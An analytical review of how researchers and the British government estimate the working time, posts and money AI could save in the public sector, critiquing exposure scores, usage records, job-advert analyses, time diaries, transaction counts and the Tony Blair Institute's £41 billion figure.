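The team also updated the AI that raters were asked to imagine. A task now counts as E1 if an AI agent with a web browser and ordinary office software could halve the time it takes. E2 still covers tasks that need deeper links to an organisation's own systems or data. Six of the seven models put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 had, as expected after three years of progress. The main difference was in the classes that need further software or image recognition, where GPT-4 had put 41% of tasks and the new models put only 12% to 24%.

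Finally, the team produced a second version of the index, calibrated to records of what people use Claude for. They used a statistical procedure to weight the seven models so that their combined scores came as close as possible to the usage figures. About 92% of those figures were zero, so the model with the lowest scores got half of the total weight. Two models got no weight. Mouchel and colleagues therefore recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do, as opposed to what people use it for.

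The table shows the number of American workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5 under each set of scores. The weight applies to E2 and E3 together.

| Weight on E2 | GPT-4's 2023 scores | Seven models with evidence | The same, calibrated to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both new versions count more exposed workers than the 2023 scores do when the weight is zero, and far fewer when it is one. Whether careful measurement raises or lowers the estimate therefore depends on the weight. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can show which weight is right, because the weight expresses how much credit to give today for software that doesn't exist yet.

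Henseke and colleagues used a British survey from 2023–24 to compare how strongly workers' reported use of AI was related to E1 exposure and to the kinds of exposure that require additional software or image recognition. The second relationship was about a third as strong as the first, though the estimates varied widely between raters and most couldn't rule out that it was half as strong. Because the survey covers only the AI people were using at the time, it doesn't show how a government should count a claims system that it plans to buy in 2029.

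In a forecast for a named department and year, however, the weight need not rest on judgement alone. The analyst can ask which systems the department has, which it has ordered and which nobody has started to build, and weight each E2 task accordingly. Some of these weights will still be guesses, but the department's IT staff can check them.

Some occupations also scored very differently on the calibrated index than they had in 2023. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Among broad groups, scores fell most in healthcare, office and administrative support, and protective services such as policing. Governments employ many people in all three, so the choice of index may matter more for a public sector estimate than for one covering the whole economy.

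### Records of what people use AI for

Observed usage seems to offer a way out of all this judgement. AI companies can see what people ask their products to do, and a program can match each conversation to a task on O*NET's list. Anthropic (2026) combined its records for Claude with O*NET's tasks and Eloundou's scores. As Mouchel and colleagues set out the calculation, the score for a task is in effect:

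**usage score = U × F × m**

U is 1 if at least 100 conversations in the sample match the task, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the task has a score of at least 0.5 in Eloundou's data, and 0 otherwise. The last term, m, lies between 0.5 and 1 and is higher if people hand the task over to Claude instead of working on it with Claude. To get a score for an occupation, Anthropic averages the task scores, weighted by Claude's estimate of how long each task takes.

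Suppose that 5,000 conversations match the task of writing routine letters, that the task passes Eloundou's test and that m is 0.7. The task scores 0.7, and would score the same with 100 conversations or a million. Now suppose that another 5,000 conversations match the task of handling difficult telephone calls, perhaps because staff ask Claude how to prepare for them. If that task is rated E0 in Eloundou's data, it scores zero, however many people use Claude for it.

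Because of the filter F, the measure isn't independent of the exposure scores that researchers test against it. A task that GPT-4 rated E0 in 2023 can never count as used, so the measure can't show that those E0 labels are wrong. Yu similarly argues that a hybrid measure of this kind can't serve as separate evidence of adoption because it includes theoretical exposure. The Financial Times reports that GPT-4's ratings match real-world usage better than newer models' ratings do. If that comparison relied on Anthropic's measure, the filter accounts for part of the match.

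Low usage doesn't prove low potential. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match had a score above zero. Some of the others scored zero because AI can't help with them, but a task can also score zero because staff use a different product, their employer blocks Claude, few people do the task, or nobody has tried using AI for it. If a tax office runs its own AI system on a closed network, that usage doesn't appear in Anthropic's records, even if every inspector uses the system daily.

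Chatbot users aren't a cross-section of the workforce, and this affects estimates based on their usage. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) changed only the platform that supplied the usage data for an employment study, and the estimated effect on employment after ChatGPT's release changed by a factor of 1.9. Data from one company's consumer and business products gave effects with opposite signs.

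Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking workers about their tasks instead of classifying their conversations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans which tasks they used AI for. They found that studies of chat logs tend to assign too many chats to generic activities that many occupations share. For example, a caseworker's letter about an overpayment might count as general business writing instead of benefits work.

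Exposure scores explained some of the differences in adoption in that survey, but far from all. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers used AI. The rest did much the same work, so feasibility doesn't explain why they didn't use AI.

The British survey provides more support for the scores, which seem to identify where AI use will spread first. Henseke and colleagues sorted workers into five equal groups by exposure. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, the predicted share using AI rose from 31% to 47% in the most exposed group and stayed below 10% in the least exposed. Workers reported their own AI use, and some of the pattern reflects digital work in general. About two-thirds of the relationship between exposure and AI use remained after accounting for the other software people used.

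High usage is limited evidence for forecasting working hours. People may use AI for a task because it improves the result or makes the work more pleasant, even if it saves less than half of the time or none.

### Scoring what AI could learn

Usage records cover past use of AI, and the original rubric covers what AI can do now. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink instead tried to score how easily AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system attempts a task many times and receives a reward for good results. AI companies now rely heavily on this method, so tasks that suit it may be the next ones that AI learns to do well.

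Their raters were again language models. A task that needs a physical body gets zero, which removed 44% of the tasks. The model scores every other task from 1 to 10 on eight questions. They include whether someone can check the result objectively, whether a computer can simulate the setting cheaply, and how quickly it becomes clear that an attempt has gone well. With S as the average of the eight answers, the index is:

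**RL = (S − 1) / 9 × 100**

A task with an average of 7 gets a score of about 67. The score measures how well the task suits this kind of training, so it can't be used as a share of working time.

The highest scores went to clerical work with clear rules and checkable results. Payroll clerks scored 75, tax preparers 71 and insurance claims clerks 70. Chief executives rank high on exposure to language models but low on this measure, because their work is hard to simulate and its results are hard to grade. In a benefits office, checking a claim against income records would probably score well, since the right answer is on file. Deciding whether a claimant's account of an illness is credible would score worse, because the office may not learn it was wrong until an appeal succeeds months later.

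Office and administrative support ranked second among 22 broad occupational groups, but was among the groups that Mouchel's calibrated index marked down most. The two results are compatible because the ranking concerns what AI companies could train their systems to do, while the index leans towards what Claude's users were already doing. For a government with a large clerical workforce, this difference could mean forecasting a modest effect for next year and a large one for 2035.

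Three different models ranked occupations almost identically on this index, with correlations of about 0.97. Some of that agreement comes from physical tasks, which the models nearly always identified in the same way. Those tasks all score zero, so any two rankings will have roofers and cleaners at the bottom. Rankings of desk jobs alone would probably agree less well. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink warn that their index doesn't predict employment, which also depends on what the training costs and how demand responds when the work gets cheaper.

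### Whether a job is a bundle of tasks

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that a job may not divide into separate tasks, and that if it does not, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". The same objection applies to every one of these measures. It has two parts, which affect an estimate of hours differently.

One problem with scoring tasks separately is that they depend on each other. A caseworker who reads a claim from beginning to end is already forming a decision. Suppose AI summaries halve the reading time in the benefits office, from 30% of the week to 15%. If caseworkers then have to go back to the file before they decide, and deciding grows from 15% to 20%, the office saves 10% of its time instead of 15%, or 165,000 hours a year instead of 247,500. The estimate can also be too low, since a program that has processed the claim could draft the letter too and save time on both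 tasks. Adding up the savings from separate tasks misses both effects. An analyst can correct for the extra deciding time through the formula's allowance for extra work, but only after watching how the office works with the tool.

Lund and colleagues argue that task lists also leave out unspoken know-how, trust, relationships and the workflow that connects one task to the next. As evidence, they cite Yin's three models, whose estimates differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. In the public sector, these would include ward sisters, police sergeants and fire station managers.

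The pattern is suggestive, but the models may have interpreted "supervising staff" differently, as Claude and Gemini apparently did. A clearer rubric could fix that without any change to the task list. Disagreement among raters shows that a score is unreliable, but not whether the work can be divided into separate tasks.

The British survey allows a more direct test of how exposed the missing work is. Its 44 activities account for only about a third of working hours, so Henseke and colleagues tested three assumptions about the rest by checking how well each version of their index predicted who used AI. A score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The index scored 0.72 if the missing time was as exposed as the listed activities, 0.66 if AI couldn't help with any of it, and 0.52 if AI could help with all of it. The unlisted work therefore seems to be a mixture, much like the listed work.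 This is reassuring about the average job, but it is little evidence about a job such as child protection, where the unlisted work may matter most.

Workers' behaviour also counts against the strongest form of the objection. Henseke and colleagues found that, within the same occupational group, activities with higher exposure scores made up more of the traffic to Claude. People evidently do separate some parts of their work and hand them to AI, and the scores give a fair idea of which parts.

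Mouchel's rule about the slowest step deals with part of the problem inside a task, but it can overlook time savings in the other steps. Among tasks for which people demonstrably used Claude, the calibrated index put 24% in the lowest class. Most of these involved some drafting or record-keeping within work that is mainly something else. For example, AI can't halve a social worker's home visit, but it may well shorten the write-up, and write-ups take many hours across thousands of visits.

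Yin doesn't want to abandon exposure measures, and in IZA World of Labor she asks researchers to publish ranges instead of single numbers. Equitable Growth also considers these estimates necessary for research on AI and jobs, provided readers know who or what produced them and under which assumptions. Scoring tasks also has a practical advantage, because people who do the job can check a task score but can hardly check an occupation's place in a ranking. A caseworker who sees that a rater has rated the task of deciding claims as E2 can explain which records the software would need and which decisions the law reserves for an official.

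In the benefits office, the entire gap between 30% and 75% comes from two tasks, reading and deciding, so the manager knows which tasks to investigate. If a trial shows that software can halve the reading time, and the department's lawyers advise that an officer must work through every decision in full, exposed time is 60%.

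## Finding out what public employees do and how long it takes

The benefits office example had a table showing the share of the year that caseworkers spend on each task. The British civil service has no comprehensive record like this for its half a million staff, so analysts have to build one from other data. They have used four main sources, each of which misses different information.

| Source | Tasks it covers | Where the time shares come from | What it leaves out |
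|---|---|---|---|
| Another country's task lists | Typical duties of an occupation | Importance ratings, or equal shares | Differences between countries and between people with the same job title |
| Job adverts | Duties that an employer advertises | The order of the duties in the advert | Dull routine work, and jobs that employers rarely advertise |
| Time-use diaries | Activities that staff record on a working day | Minutes in the diary | Detail within each activity, and any day without a diary |
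| Transaction counts | Steps in processing an application | Usually nothing, so equal shares | Work that doesn't begin with an application |

### Task lists from another country

Analysts often link national job codes to O*NET through ISCO-08, the International Labour Organization's classification of occupations. They convert the national code to an ISCO code and then to an American one, and assign the American score to the national job.

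National occupation codes often don't match American codes one to one. Suppose a national code for benefit officials corresponds to two American occupations, one with an exposure of 0.7 and the other with 0.3. An analyst who splits the staff evenly between them gets 0.5. If 80% of the officials do the first kind of work, the right answer is 0.62, but the analyst can't learn that share from the codes alone.

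Even when a job cleanly matches an occupation, two task lists for that occupation can differ. In *Beyond Automation*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) had the same AI model score an economist's tasks from O*NET and ISCO. The 13 core O*NET tasks averaged 0.65 and the 12 ISCO tasks averaged 0.74. The familiar threshold for high risk is 0.70, so the choice of list could decide whether a government's economists count as replaceable. Part of the gap arises because the O*NET average gives more weight to important tasks, while the ISCO average weights all tasks equally. The lists also differ in content, as ISCO's is mostly analysis and O*NET's includes more advice and document review.

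Neither list records how long an economist spends on each task. O*NET's importance ratings are a poor substitute for time data, because a social worker may rate giving evidence in court as essential but do it only twice a year. The British index by Henseke and colleagues also relies on importance ratings, so it has the same weakness. Unlike borrowed lists, though, it describes British jobs, so nobody has to match them to American codes, and it can give two people with the same job title different scores.

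### Job adverts

"Beyond Automation" uses the British civil service's own job adverts, which describe particular posts instead of typical occupations. Ledingham and most of the co-authors work for the Government Digital Service (GDS), the government's central digital unit. Their data cover 193,497 vacancies from January 2019 to December 2024, in 37 departments and agencies that employ 85% of the civil service. An AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extracted 1,542,411 tasks from the adverts and scored each from 0 to 1 for "potential automation of the task with GPT technology". The instructions didn't mention quality or time saved, so a score of 0.7 can't be converted into minutes saved.

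The adverts show how much jobs with the same title can differ. O*NET has one entry for economists, but the civil service advertised 2,773 economist posts listing almost 21,000 tasks, and their exposure varied widely. Ledingham and colleagues sorted all the posts into four groups by the average and spread of their task scores. About 21% had low exposure throughout and 18% had high exposure throughout. The rest, more than 60%, combined tasks AI could do with tasks it couldn't.

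Junior staff were more exposed than senior staff. Among posts that AI could partly automate, it would free a median of 48% of the working week in the lowest-paid tenth and 21% in the highest-paid tenth. Whole economies show the opposite pattern because their low-paid workers include cleaners and roofers, whereas many low-paid civil servants process records.

Adverts don't say how long each task takes. Ledingham and colleagues assumed that employers list the biggest tasks first, which some hiring managers had told them, and gave each task three-quarters of the time of the one before it:

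**time share of task k = 0.75^(k−1) ÷ the sum of these values over all tasks in the advert**

One example is a visa post with six tasks. The first task takes 30% of the week and the last takes 7%. Two tasks, processing visit visas and printing documents, score at least 0.7 and together take up 53% of the week. If all six tasks took equal time, these two would take up 33%.

The rule's time estimates also depend on how finely the model divides an advert into tasks. In a sample of 200 adverts, the model found an average of 12 tasks per advert where a human reader found 8. The rule gives the first of 8 tasks 28% of the week. If the model splits that task into three and finds 12 tasks in all, those three together get 60%.

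Across the whole civil service, switching to equal time shares made little difference to the savings, probably because the most exposed tasks come early in some adverts and late in others. This gives some reassurance about the total but not about any single post, and it doesn't show whether either assumption matches a real working week. Ledingham and colleagues also warn that adverts are promotional and tend to omit routine administration, so their estimate could be too low.

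### From adverts to £6.3 billion

To put a value on the time, Ledingham and colleagues counted every task with a score of 0.7 or more as fully automated and every other task as unaffected. They then divided the posts at a threshold of 80%. If highly exposed tasks fill at least 80% of the week, the whole salary counts as a potential cost reduction. Below that level, only the exposed part counts, as a productivity gain:

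**productivity gain = salary × share of the week spent on highly exposed tasks**

The visa post has a salary of £38,680, so it contributes a gain of about £20,500 a year. If the threshold were 50% instead of 80%, the entire £38,680 would count as a cost reduction.

| Share of the week on highly exposed tasks | Full-time posts | Annual value |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 34,182 | £1.1 billion in cost reductions |
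| Some, but under 80% | 392,065 | £5.2 billion in productivity gains |
| None | 89,901 | None |

This sets three multipliers in the general formula for hours saved to 100%: the fraction of time saved on an exposed task, the adoption rate and the allowance for checking. The £6.3 billion is therefore a high ceiling on the savings implied by the scores. It is nearly a third of the civil service's £20 billion salary bill, as given in the same study.

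Ledingham and colleagues call the 80% threshold conservative and point out that earlier researchers used 70%. But the 70% in Arntz and colleagues' work is a probability, so it can't justify a threshold for a share of the working week. A post at the 80% threshold also has a fifth of its work left, about a day a week. The £1.1 billion saving includes the salary for that day, so it can be achieved in full only if a colleague does the remaining work without extra pay or nobody does it.

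"Beyond Automation" also gives two estimates of how many jobs AI could take over completely. The 80% rule gives just under 7% of posts. The sorting into four groups gives 18% of adverts, which the paper describes as jobs that "could be fully automated". Quoting the 18% next to the £1.1 billion would combine results from two methods.

The estimated productivity gains depend heavily on the cut-off of 0.7. The model usually gave scores in steps of 0.1, so a task that moves from 0.6 to 0.7 goes from being counted as saving no time to saving all of its time. A third of all tasks scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and counting them too would raise the gains to £10 billion. Four AI experts, none of them chosen for their knowledge of the jobs, also scored 100 of the tasks. They ranked the tasks in a broadly similar order to the model (an average rank correlation of 0.67), but the model tended to give higher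 scores, so more tasks reach the cut-off. The experts also agreed poorly with each other, so their scores can't establish where the cut-off should be.

Senior posts are over-represented because departments advertise them more often. Administrative assistants and officers, the most junior grades, make up 23% of the civil service but 11% of the adverts, while the two grades just below the senior civil service make up 16% of staff and 24% of adverts. The Department for Work and Pensions employs 16% of civil servants but placed only 3% of the adverts. Ledingham and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to under-represented grades, departments and professions, which raised the share of posts over the 80% threshold from 4% of adverts to almost 7% of the workforce. The correction is reliable only if the few junior posts advertised are typical of the rest. Reweighting also could not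 correct for the departments missing from the sample, which employ 15% of staff.

The £5.2 billion figure also depends on the assumption that staff spend the freed time on work worth their full salary. Ledingham and colleagues used the AI model to choose one remaining task for each person to focus on. On average, people would spend 91 more minutes a week dealing with stakeholders and 72 more on team leadership. For the lowest-paid tenth, the most common choices included administrative support and records management, which are the kinds of work that AI was supposed to do for them.

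### An hour worth £1,000

The estimate has since entered official guidance with a serious error. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), which British officials use to write business cases for technology projects, equates the £5.2 billion in productivity gains with "5.2m working hours". That would value an hour of a civil servant's time at £1,000:

**£5.2 billion ÷ 5.2 million hours = £1,000 an hour**

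"Beyond Automation" gives 5.2 million hours per week, and the guidance leaves out the last two words. Over 52 paid weeks, the calculation becomes:

**£5.2 billion ÷ (5.2 million × 52 hours) = £19 an hour**

This is close to a normal wage. The average salary in the study is £39,819 for a 37-hour week, or about £20.70 an hour. At that rate, 5.2 million hours a year would be worth £108 million, about 2% of the sum in the guidance.

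The missing words also make the estimate look much smaller than it is. Divided among the 392,065 posts, 5.2 million hours is about 13 hours each. Ledingham and colleagues mean 13 hours a week, more than a third of working time, but a reader of the guidance would take it as 13 hours a year.

Elsewhere, the same guidance says that clinicians spend nearly a third of their working hours on documentation, or 3.5 hours a week. That figure seems to be missing a digit. Ledingham and colleagues cite the same survey, by the software company Nuance, and give 13.5 hours, which fits a third of a full-time week. An official who used the lower figure in a business case for an AI note-taking tool would understate the time spent on documentation by almost three-quarters.

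The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* also quotes an earlier GDS estimate of £23.7 billion for AI and automation in the wider public sector. Of this, £13.6 billion comes from automating 25% of tasks in health, £7.5 billion from automating around a third in education, and £2.6 billion from automating 29% in policing. Converting a share of tasks into money requires knowing how long the tasks take, so these estimates depend on time data too.

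### Asking staff to keep diaries

In February 2024, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked public employees across Great Britain to keep an online diary on two working days. They recorded their main activity in each ten-minute slot, along with up to five things they were doing at the same time. The pilot survey collected 3,005 usable diaries from 1,915 people.

A later ONS analysis of the diaries found that 40% of working time went on work specific to one service, such as teaching, treating patients or policing, and 60% on activities common to many services, including meetings, emails and record-keeping. Frontline workers spent 66% of their time on service-specific work, compared with 13% for other staff. Frontline workers also spent only 6% of their time on records management, compared with 17% for other staff, which limits how much time an AI note-taking tool could save on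 the front line.

People did more than one task at once for 16% of their working time, and about half of that time included records management. If a nurse updates notes while watching a patient, software that writes the notes will free some of the nurse's attention but won't shorten the shift, because the patient still needs watching.

ONS found that staff who did any records management as a main activity spent an average of 2 hours and 42 minutes a day on it, but that average excludes everyone who did none. A forecaster who multiplied it by the size of the whole workforce would overestimate the total time spent on records management. ONS also warns against adding up its daily averages to get weekly or annual totals, because it didn't adjust the sample for working patterns, so someone who works two days a week can count for as much as someone who works five.

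### How the Turing Institute reached 41%

Hashem, Bright and colleagues (2025) combined these diaries with exposure scores. *Mapping the Potential*, their report for the Alan Turing Institute, is the source of the estimate that AI could support 41% of public sector working time. They adapted Eloundou and colleagues' rubric to public sector work, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025). For each activity, they considered what the activity involves, which methods and tools staff use, and what the technology can do.

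The diaries contained 91 activities in 20 groups. Each activity got a score between 0 and 1 that reflected its complexity, how much it depends on personal contact and how much an error would matter (Werner, 2025, *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*). Multiplying each score by the time in the diaries and adding up the results gives the exposed share. Teachers, for example, spend nearly 100 minutes a day on lesson planning, and AI could support up to 75% of it, so lesson planning accounts for at most 75 minutes of exposed time a day.

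Hashem and colleagues found that education had the highest exposed share, at 49%, and healthcare the lowest, at 33%. The diaries help explain the gap. Staff who look after patients do so for more than six hours a day, and much of that work is physical or face-to-face. Teachers also spend most of the day with pupils, but they prepare lessons and mark work too, which both involve a lot of text. The exposed share was 38% for frontline workers and 46% for other staff.

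This estimate of exposed time is better than one based on job adverts because it uses real diaries. The scores are no more reliable, though, and a broad activity such as "writing or reviewing reports" gets the same score whether the report is a routine update or an investigation into a death in custody. The study did not assess costs. The UK Statistics Authority noted in the same review that there was still no agreed view on whether large productivity gains from AI in the public sector were feasible or what they would cost.

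### How "supported" became "saved"

AI saves only part of the time spent on the tasks it supports. If it can support 75 minutes of a teacher's planning and halves the time that work takes, the teacher saves about 37 minutes. If the teacher instead uses the help to prepare better lessons in the same time, the teacher saves no time.

A June 2025 government press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, blurred the distinction between work AI could support and time it would save. It correctly described lesson planning as work that AI could support. In the next sentence, it said that civil servants spend around 30 minutes a day on emails and that AI "could cut this effort by over 70%". If the 70% is an exposure score, as the context suggests, the press release counted all 21 minutes of exposed email work as time saved. If AI halved the time spent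 on that work, the saving would be about 10 minutes a day.

The press release also reported 41% of time as 41% of tasks. These shares can differ a good deal. In the benefits office, two of the five tasks (40%) were exposed, but they took up 55% of the year.

Another way to estimate AI savings from time diaries is to start with what staff said took too long. Nguyen (2025), in *Working time in the public sector*, used these answers as a guide to where AI might help. Staff considered 41% of the time they spent on forms and 28% of the time they spent on meetings and events to be too much. Nguyen concludes that the processes AI could streamline take up about a fifth of employees' time. However, that figure is 19% of the time spent on activities common to many services, which make up only 60% of working time, so the share of all working time is about 11%.

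The complaints may also have remedies other than AI. When ONS asked how to save time, the most common theme was resource planning, especially having more staff, and some people wanted computer systems that share data so they wouldn't have to type the same information twice. According to Nguyen, staff also said that 18% of the time they spent on reports needed to be longer. If AI speeds up report-writing, some of them will probably use the time saved to write the reports properly.

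### Public employees in other countries

Surveys of AI use offer a rough check on whether the British scores identify the right activities elsewhere. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public employees in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025. More than 70% of those who had used generative AI used it to write emails, and more than half used it to read, review or edit documents. Use was lowest for work directly with the public. This order broadly matches the Turing Institute's scores, which are high for emails and documents and low for personal contact.

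Use also differed between professions, which a single national score would not show. Staff in social welfare and housing used generative AI less than any other group, but those who used it often did so for meeting minutes. For most tasks, South Africans used it more than people in the other regions did.

The survey is a weak check on estimates of hours because it measures whether people use AI for emails, not how many minutes they spend on them. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited people through a paid online panel, and 64% of them were under 40, so the levels of AI use don't represent any country's public workforce. Some of the team also worked on the 41% estimate. An American or South African ministry could reasonably use the results to choose which activities to time first, but it would still need its own time diaries to find out how long they take.

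### Counting transactions

Researchers can also start from the work that arrives instead of the people who do it. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many transactions the British central government carries out with the public, such as issuing a licence or deciding a benefit claim. It found 377 services that together handle about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of these are checks, by people and computers, on whether a vehicle is taxed, and they need no official.

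That left 201 services in which somebody has to make a decision, with about 143 million transactions a year. For each one, the researchers read the public web page, worked out what officials would have to do, and picked matching tasks from a list of 193 in ISCO. They then calculated the share of tasks that are routine, meaning they follow explicit rules. A service with eight tasks, six of them routine, scores 0.75. The researchers called a service highly automatable if it scored above 0.75. By this measure, 149 of the 201 services were highly automatable, and they handled 84% of the transactions.

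Straub and colleagues illustrated the opportunity by supposing that AI saves one minute on each of these:

**143 million × 84% × 1 minute = 120 million minutes, or 2 million hours**

At about 1,690 working hours a year, that equals roughly 1,200 full-time staff. One minute on all 143 million would come to 2.4 million hours, or about 1,400 staff. At the average salary in the GDS study, 1,200 posts cost about £48 million a year, and probably less in practice because junior staff handle most of this work.

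The one-minute saving is an illustration, and nobody timed the transactions. Straub and colleagues also had no data on how much of the work is already automatic, so some services may not have a minute left to save. And because they gave every task equal time, a service can score high even if its routine work takes little time. Suppose a service has six one-minute filing steps and two half-hour decisions. It scores 0.75, but the routine steps take up only 6 of its 66 minutes.

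Some of the transaction counts are old. The government stopped publishing them in a single place after 2017, and services change so quickly that the researchers could find figures for only 118 of the 377. They estimated the rest from visits to each service's web page. The 118 include most of the largest services and account for about 90% of the volume, which limits the effect of the missing figures. Because services change so quickly, software built for one may outlive it, so Straub and colleagues recommend automating steps that recur across many services, such as checking information and filing documents.

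Computer Weekly's *Turing Institute* made the result sound easier to achieve by changing "highly automatable" to "easily automated", although the measure doesn't account for cost or difficulty. The article also quotes Jonathan Bright, one of the researchers, as saying that saving a minute per transaction would free up "hundreds of thousands of hours", well below the paper's figure of 2 million.

Transaction counts are most useful as a check on the other sources. GDS estimated from job adverts that AI could save 5.2 million hours a week, or about 240 million hours over a working year of 46.5 weeks. To save that much time on the 120 million highly automatable transactions, AI would have to save two hours on each. Few licence renewals can take an official that long, so most of the saving would have to come from other work.

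The transaction counts leave out plenty of work. They cover new applications but not the upkeep of existing cases. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, they include about 444,000 new claims a year but none of the work on almost 1.4 million existing ones. They also leave out policy teams, prisons and finance departments. Neither adverts nor transaction counts can show whether AI could save 240 million hours on this omitted work, because neither records how long it takes.

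## Converting exposed time into hours, posts and money

Good time data would show how much of the working year goes on exposed tasks, but a finance ministry budgets in posts and pounds. Analysts convert time into posts and money by multiplying several more assumptions together, and they usually finish by valuing the saved hours at the wage. The two best-known British estimates, the Tony Blair Institute's £41 billion a year and the government's £45 billion, both depend heavily on this conversion.

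### The benefits office in hours and pounds

Task scoring put the benefits office's exposed time at 52.5%, counting tasks that need extra software at half weight. An analyst who doesn't yet know which software the office will buy might reasonably start with that figure. Suppose AI halves the time exposed tasks take, staff use it for 60% of that work, and checking and correction use up a quarter of the time saved. Each of the 1,000 caseworkers earns £33,000 for 1,650 hours, or £20 an hour. The adoption rate, the allowance for checking and the pay are invented.

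| Step | Share of the year | Hours | Posts | Value at £20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed time | 52.5% | 866,250 | 525 | £17.3 million |
| AI halves it | 26.25% | 433,125 | 263 | £8.7 million |
| Staff use AI for 60% of the work | 15.75% | 259,875 | 158 | £5.2 million |
| Checking uses up a quarter of the saving | 11.8% | 194,906 | 118 | £3.9 million |

The office saves about 195,000 hours. Some of the assumptions behind that figure are likely to be further off than others. The next table changes one assumption at a time. For exposed time, the low end of the range gives no weight to tasks that need extra software, and the high end gives them full weight. The other ranges are guesses.

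| Assumption | Range | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 20% to 90% | 65,000 to 292,000 |
| Exposed time | 30% to 75% | 111,000 to 278,000 |
| Time AI cuts from an exposed task | 25% to 60% | 97,000 to 234,000 |
| Share of the saving lost to checking | 60% to 10% | 104,000 to 234,000 |

Adoption affects the result most. It is also the easiest of the four to measure once the office has the tool, because the software can record how often staff use it.

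The table probably understates how much the hours saved depend on the time AI cuts from each task, because it treats checking as a fixed share of the saving. A caseworker who checks a letter has to read all of it, however quickly the AI wrote it. In the example, checking takes 12.5% of the task's original time. If AI cut the task by 25% instead of 50% and checking still took 12.5%, checking would use up half of the saving. The office would then save 65,000 hours, not the 97,000 that a fixed share implies. If AI cut the task by only 12.5%, the office would save nothing.

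### From GPT-4's ratings to £41 billion

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) made a similar calculation for nearly 6 million British public employees. GPT-4 rated the tasks listed in O*NET, an American database, and the institute combined the ratings with data from Britain's Labour Force Survey.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could partly automate | Over 40% |
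| Working time saved | A fifth |
| The same, without savings in professions short of staff | A sixth |
| Value of that time | £41 billion a year |
| After long-run running costs of about £4 billion | £37 billion a year |

The estimate covers sensors and advanced robots as well as software, so it isn't directly comparable with scores for chatbots.

Converting time to money is close to a single multiplication. The public sector's wage bill was £240 billion in 2022–23, and a sixth of that is £40 billion. The £41 billion is the saving if the public sector used AI "to its fullest possible extent", which in effect assumes 100% adoption. The saving also requires the government to cut the hours it pays for by the amount of time saved.

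The institute left 2.3 million workers in professions with severe shortages out of its savings estimate, including doctors, nurses, care workers and teachers of maths, science and languages. Many of them do unpaid overtime, and the institute assumed that AI would shorten that overtime and improve their work instead of leading to job cuts. This makes the estimate more conservative than one that converts every saved hour into money.

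However, the exclusion concentrates the cuts on everyone else. The institute equates a sixth of the workforce with about a million workers. If none of them come from the excluded 2.3 million, the other 3.7 million or so, who include administrators, teaching assistants and police staff, would lose about 27% of their posts.

Dunton (2024) reports in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* that the institute estimated about 1.15 million eventual job losses, with annual savings of £10 billion by the end of the parliament elected in 2024 and £34 billion by the end of the next. The article's introduction gives the period for the job losses as two parliaments, but the text below it gives two decades. The difference matters because a slower reduction can rely more on people who would leave anyway.

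The institute also counted the costs of better data systems, AI specialists, technology, training and redundancy, which many headline estimates omit. These costs average £4 billion a year in the first parliament and £7 billion in the second, then settle at about £4 billion. The long-run cost is about £800 a year for each of the public sector's 5 million full-time equivalents, compared with gross savings of about £8,200 each.

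That imbalance explains why the Tony Blair Institute found the net benefits "only somewhat sensitive" to the cost and speed of the rollout when it varied them in the full paper's sensitivity test. If running costs doubled to £8 billion, the long-run saving would fall from £37 billion to £33 billion. If AI saved half as much time as GPT-4 estimated, the saving would fall to about £16.5 billion. The test kept the task ratings fixed, so it couldn't measure how much the net benefits depend on them.

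A comparison by Henseke and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the choice of AI model matters. The nine models they tried on British jobs gave mean exposures from 0.29 to 0.46. If a different model lowered the institute's time savings by the same proportion, from the top of that range to the bottom, £41 billion would become about £26 billion.

The institute also forecast that if the government banked these savings, public debt in 2050 would be lower by 27% of GDP. This forecast depends on many things, from GPT-4's interpretation of short American task descriptions to the willingness of several future governments to cut posts.

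The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024) is more open about uncertainty than the institute's public-sector report of four months earlier. It estimates that AI could save almost a quarter of private-sector working time, but gives a range of 1 to 3 million for the jobs AI could eventually displace. It also warns that most small firms could not afford to develop custom software trained on their own data. A district council that needs software for its own planning files could have the same problem.

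### How GPT-4 rated the tasks

GPT-4 rated 19,281 tasks in several stages. It first sorted each task by features that the institute thought would determine whether AI could do it. The institute added this step because GPT-4 had struggled with some sample tasks without guidance. The answers then went into a second prompt, which included an initial assessment of whether AI was likely to be able to do the task. In the last stage, GPT-4 chose the type of tool (from free software to custom systems and expensive equipment), estimated the time saved and judged whether the tool would be worth its cost.

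Card's *Credible Estimates and Open Science* reports large estimated time savings for administrative and secretarial jobs and small ones for ambulance staff and probation officers. That ranking is plausible, but other exposure indices also put desk work well above physical or face-to-face work, so it is weak evidence that the time savings are right.

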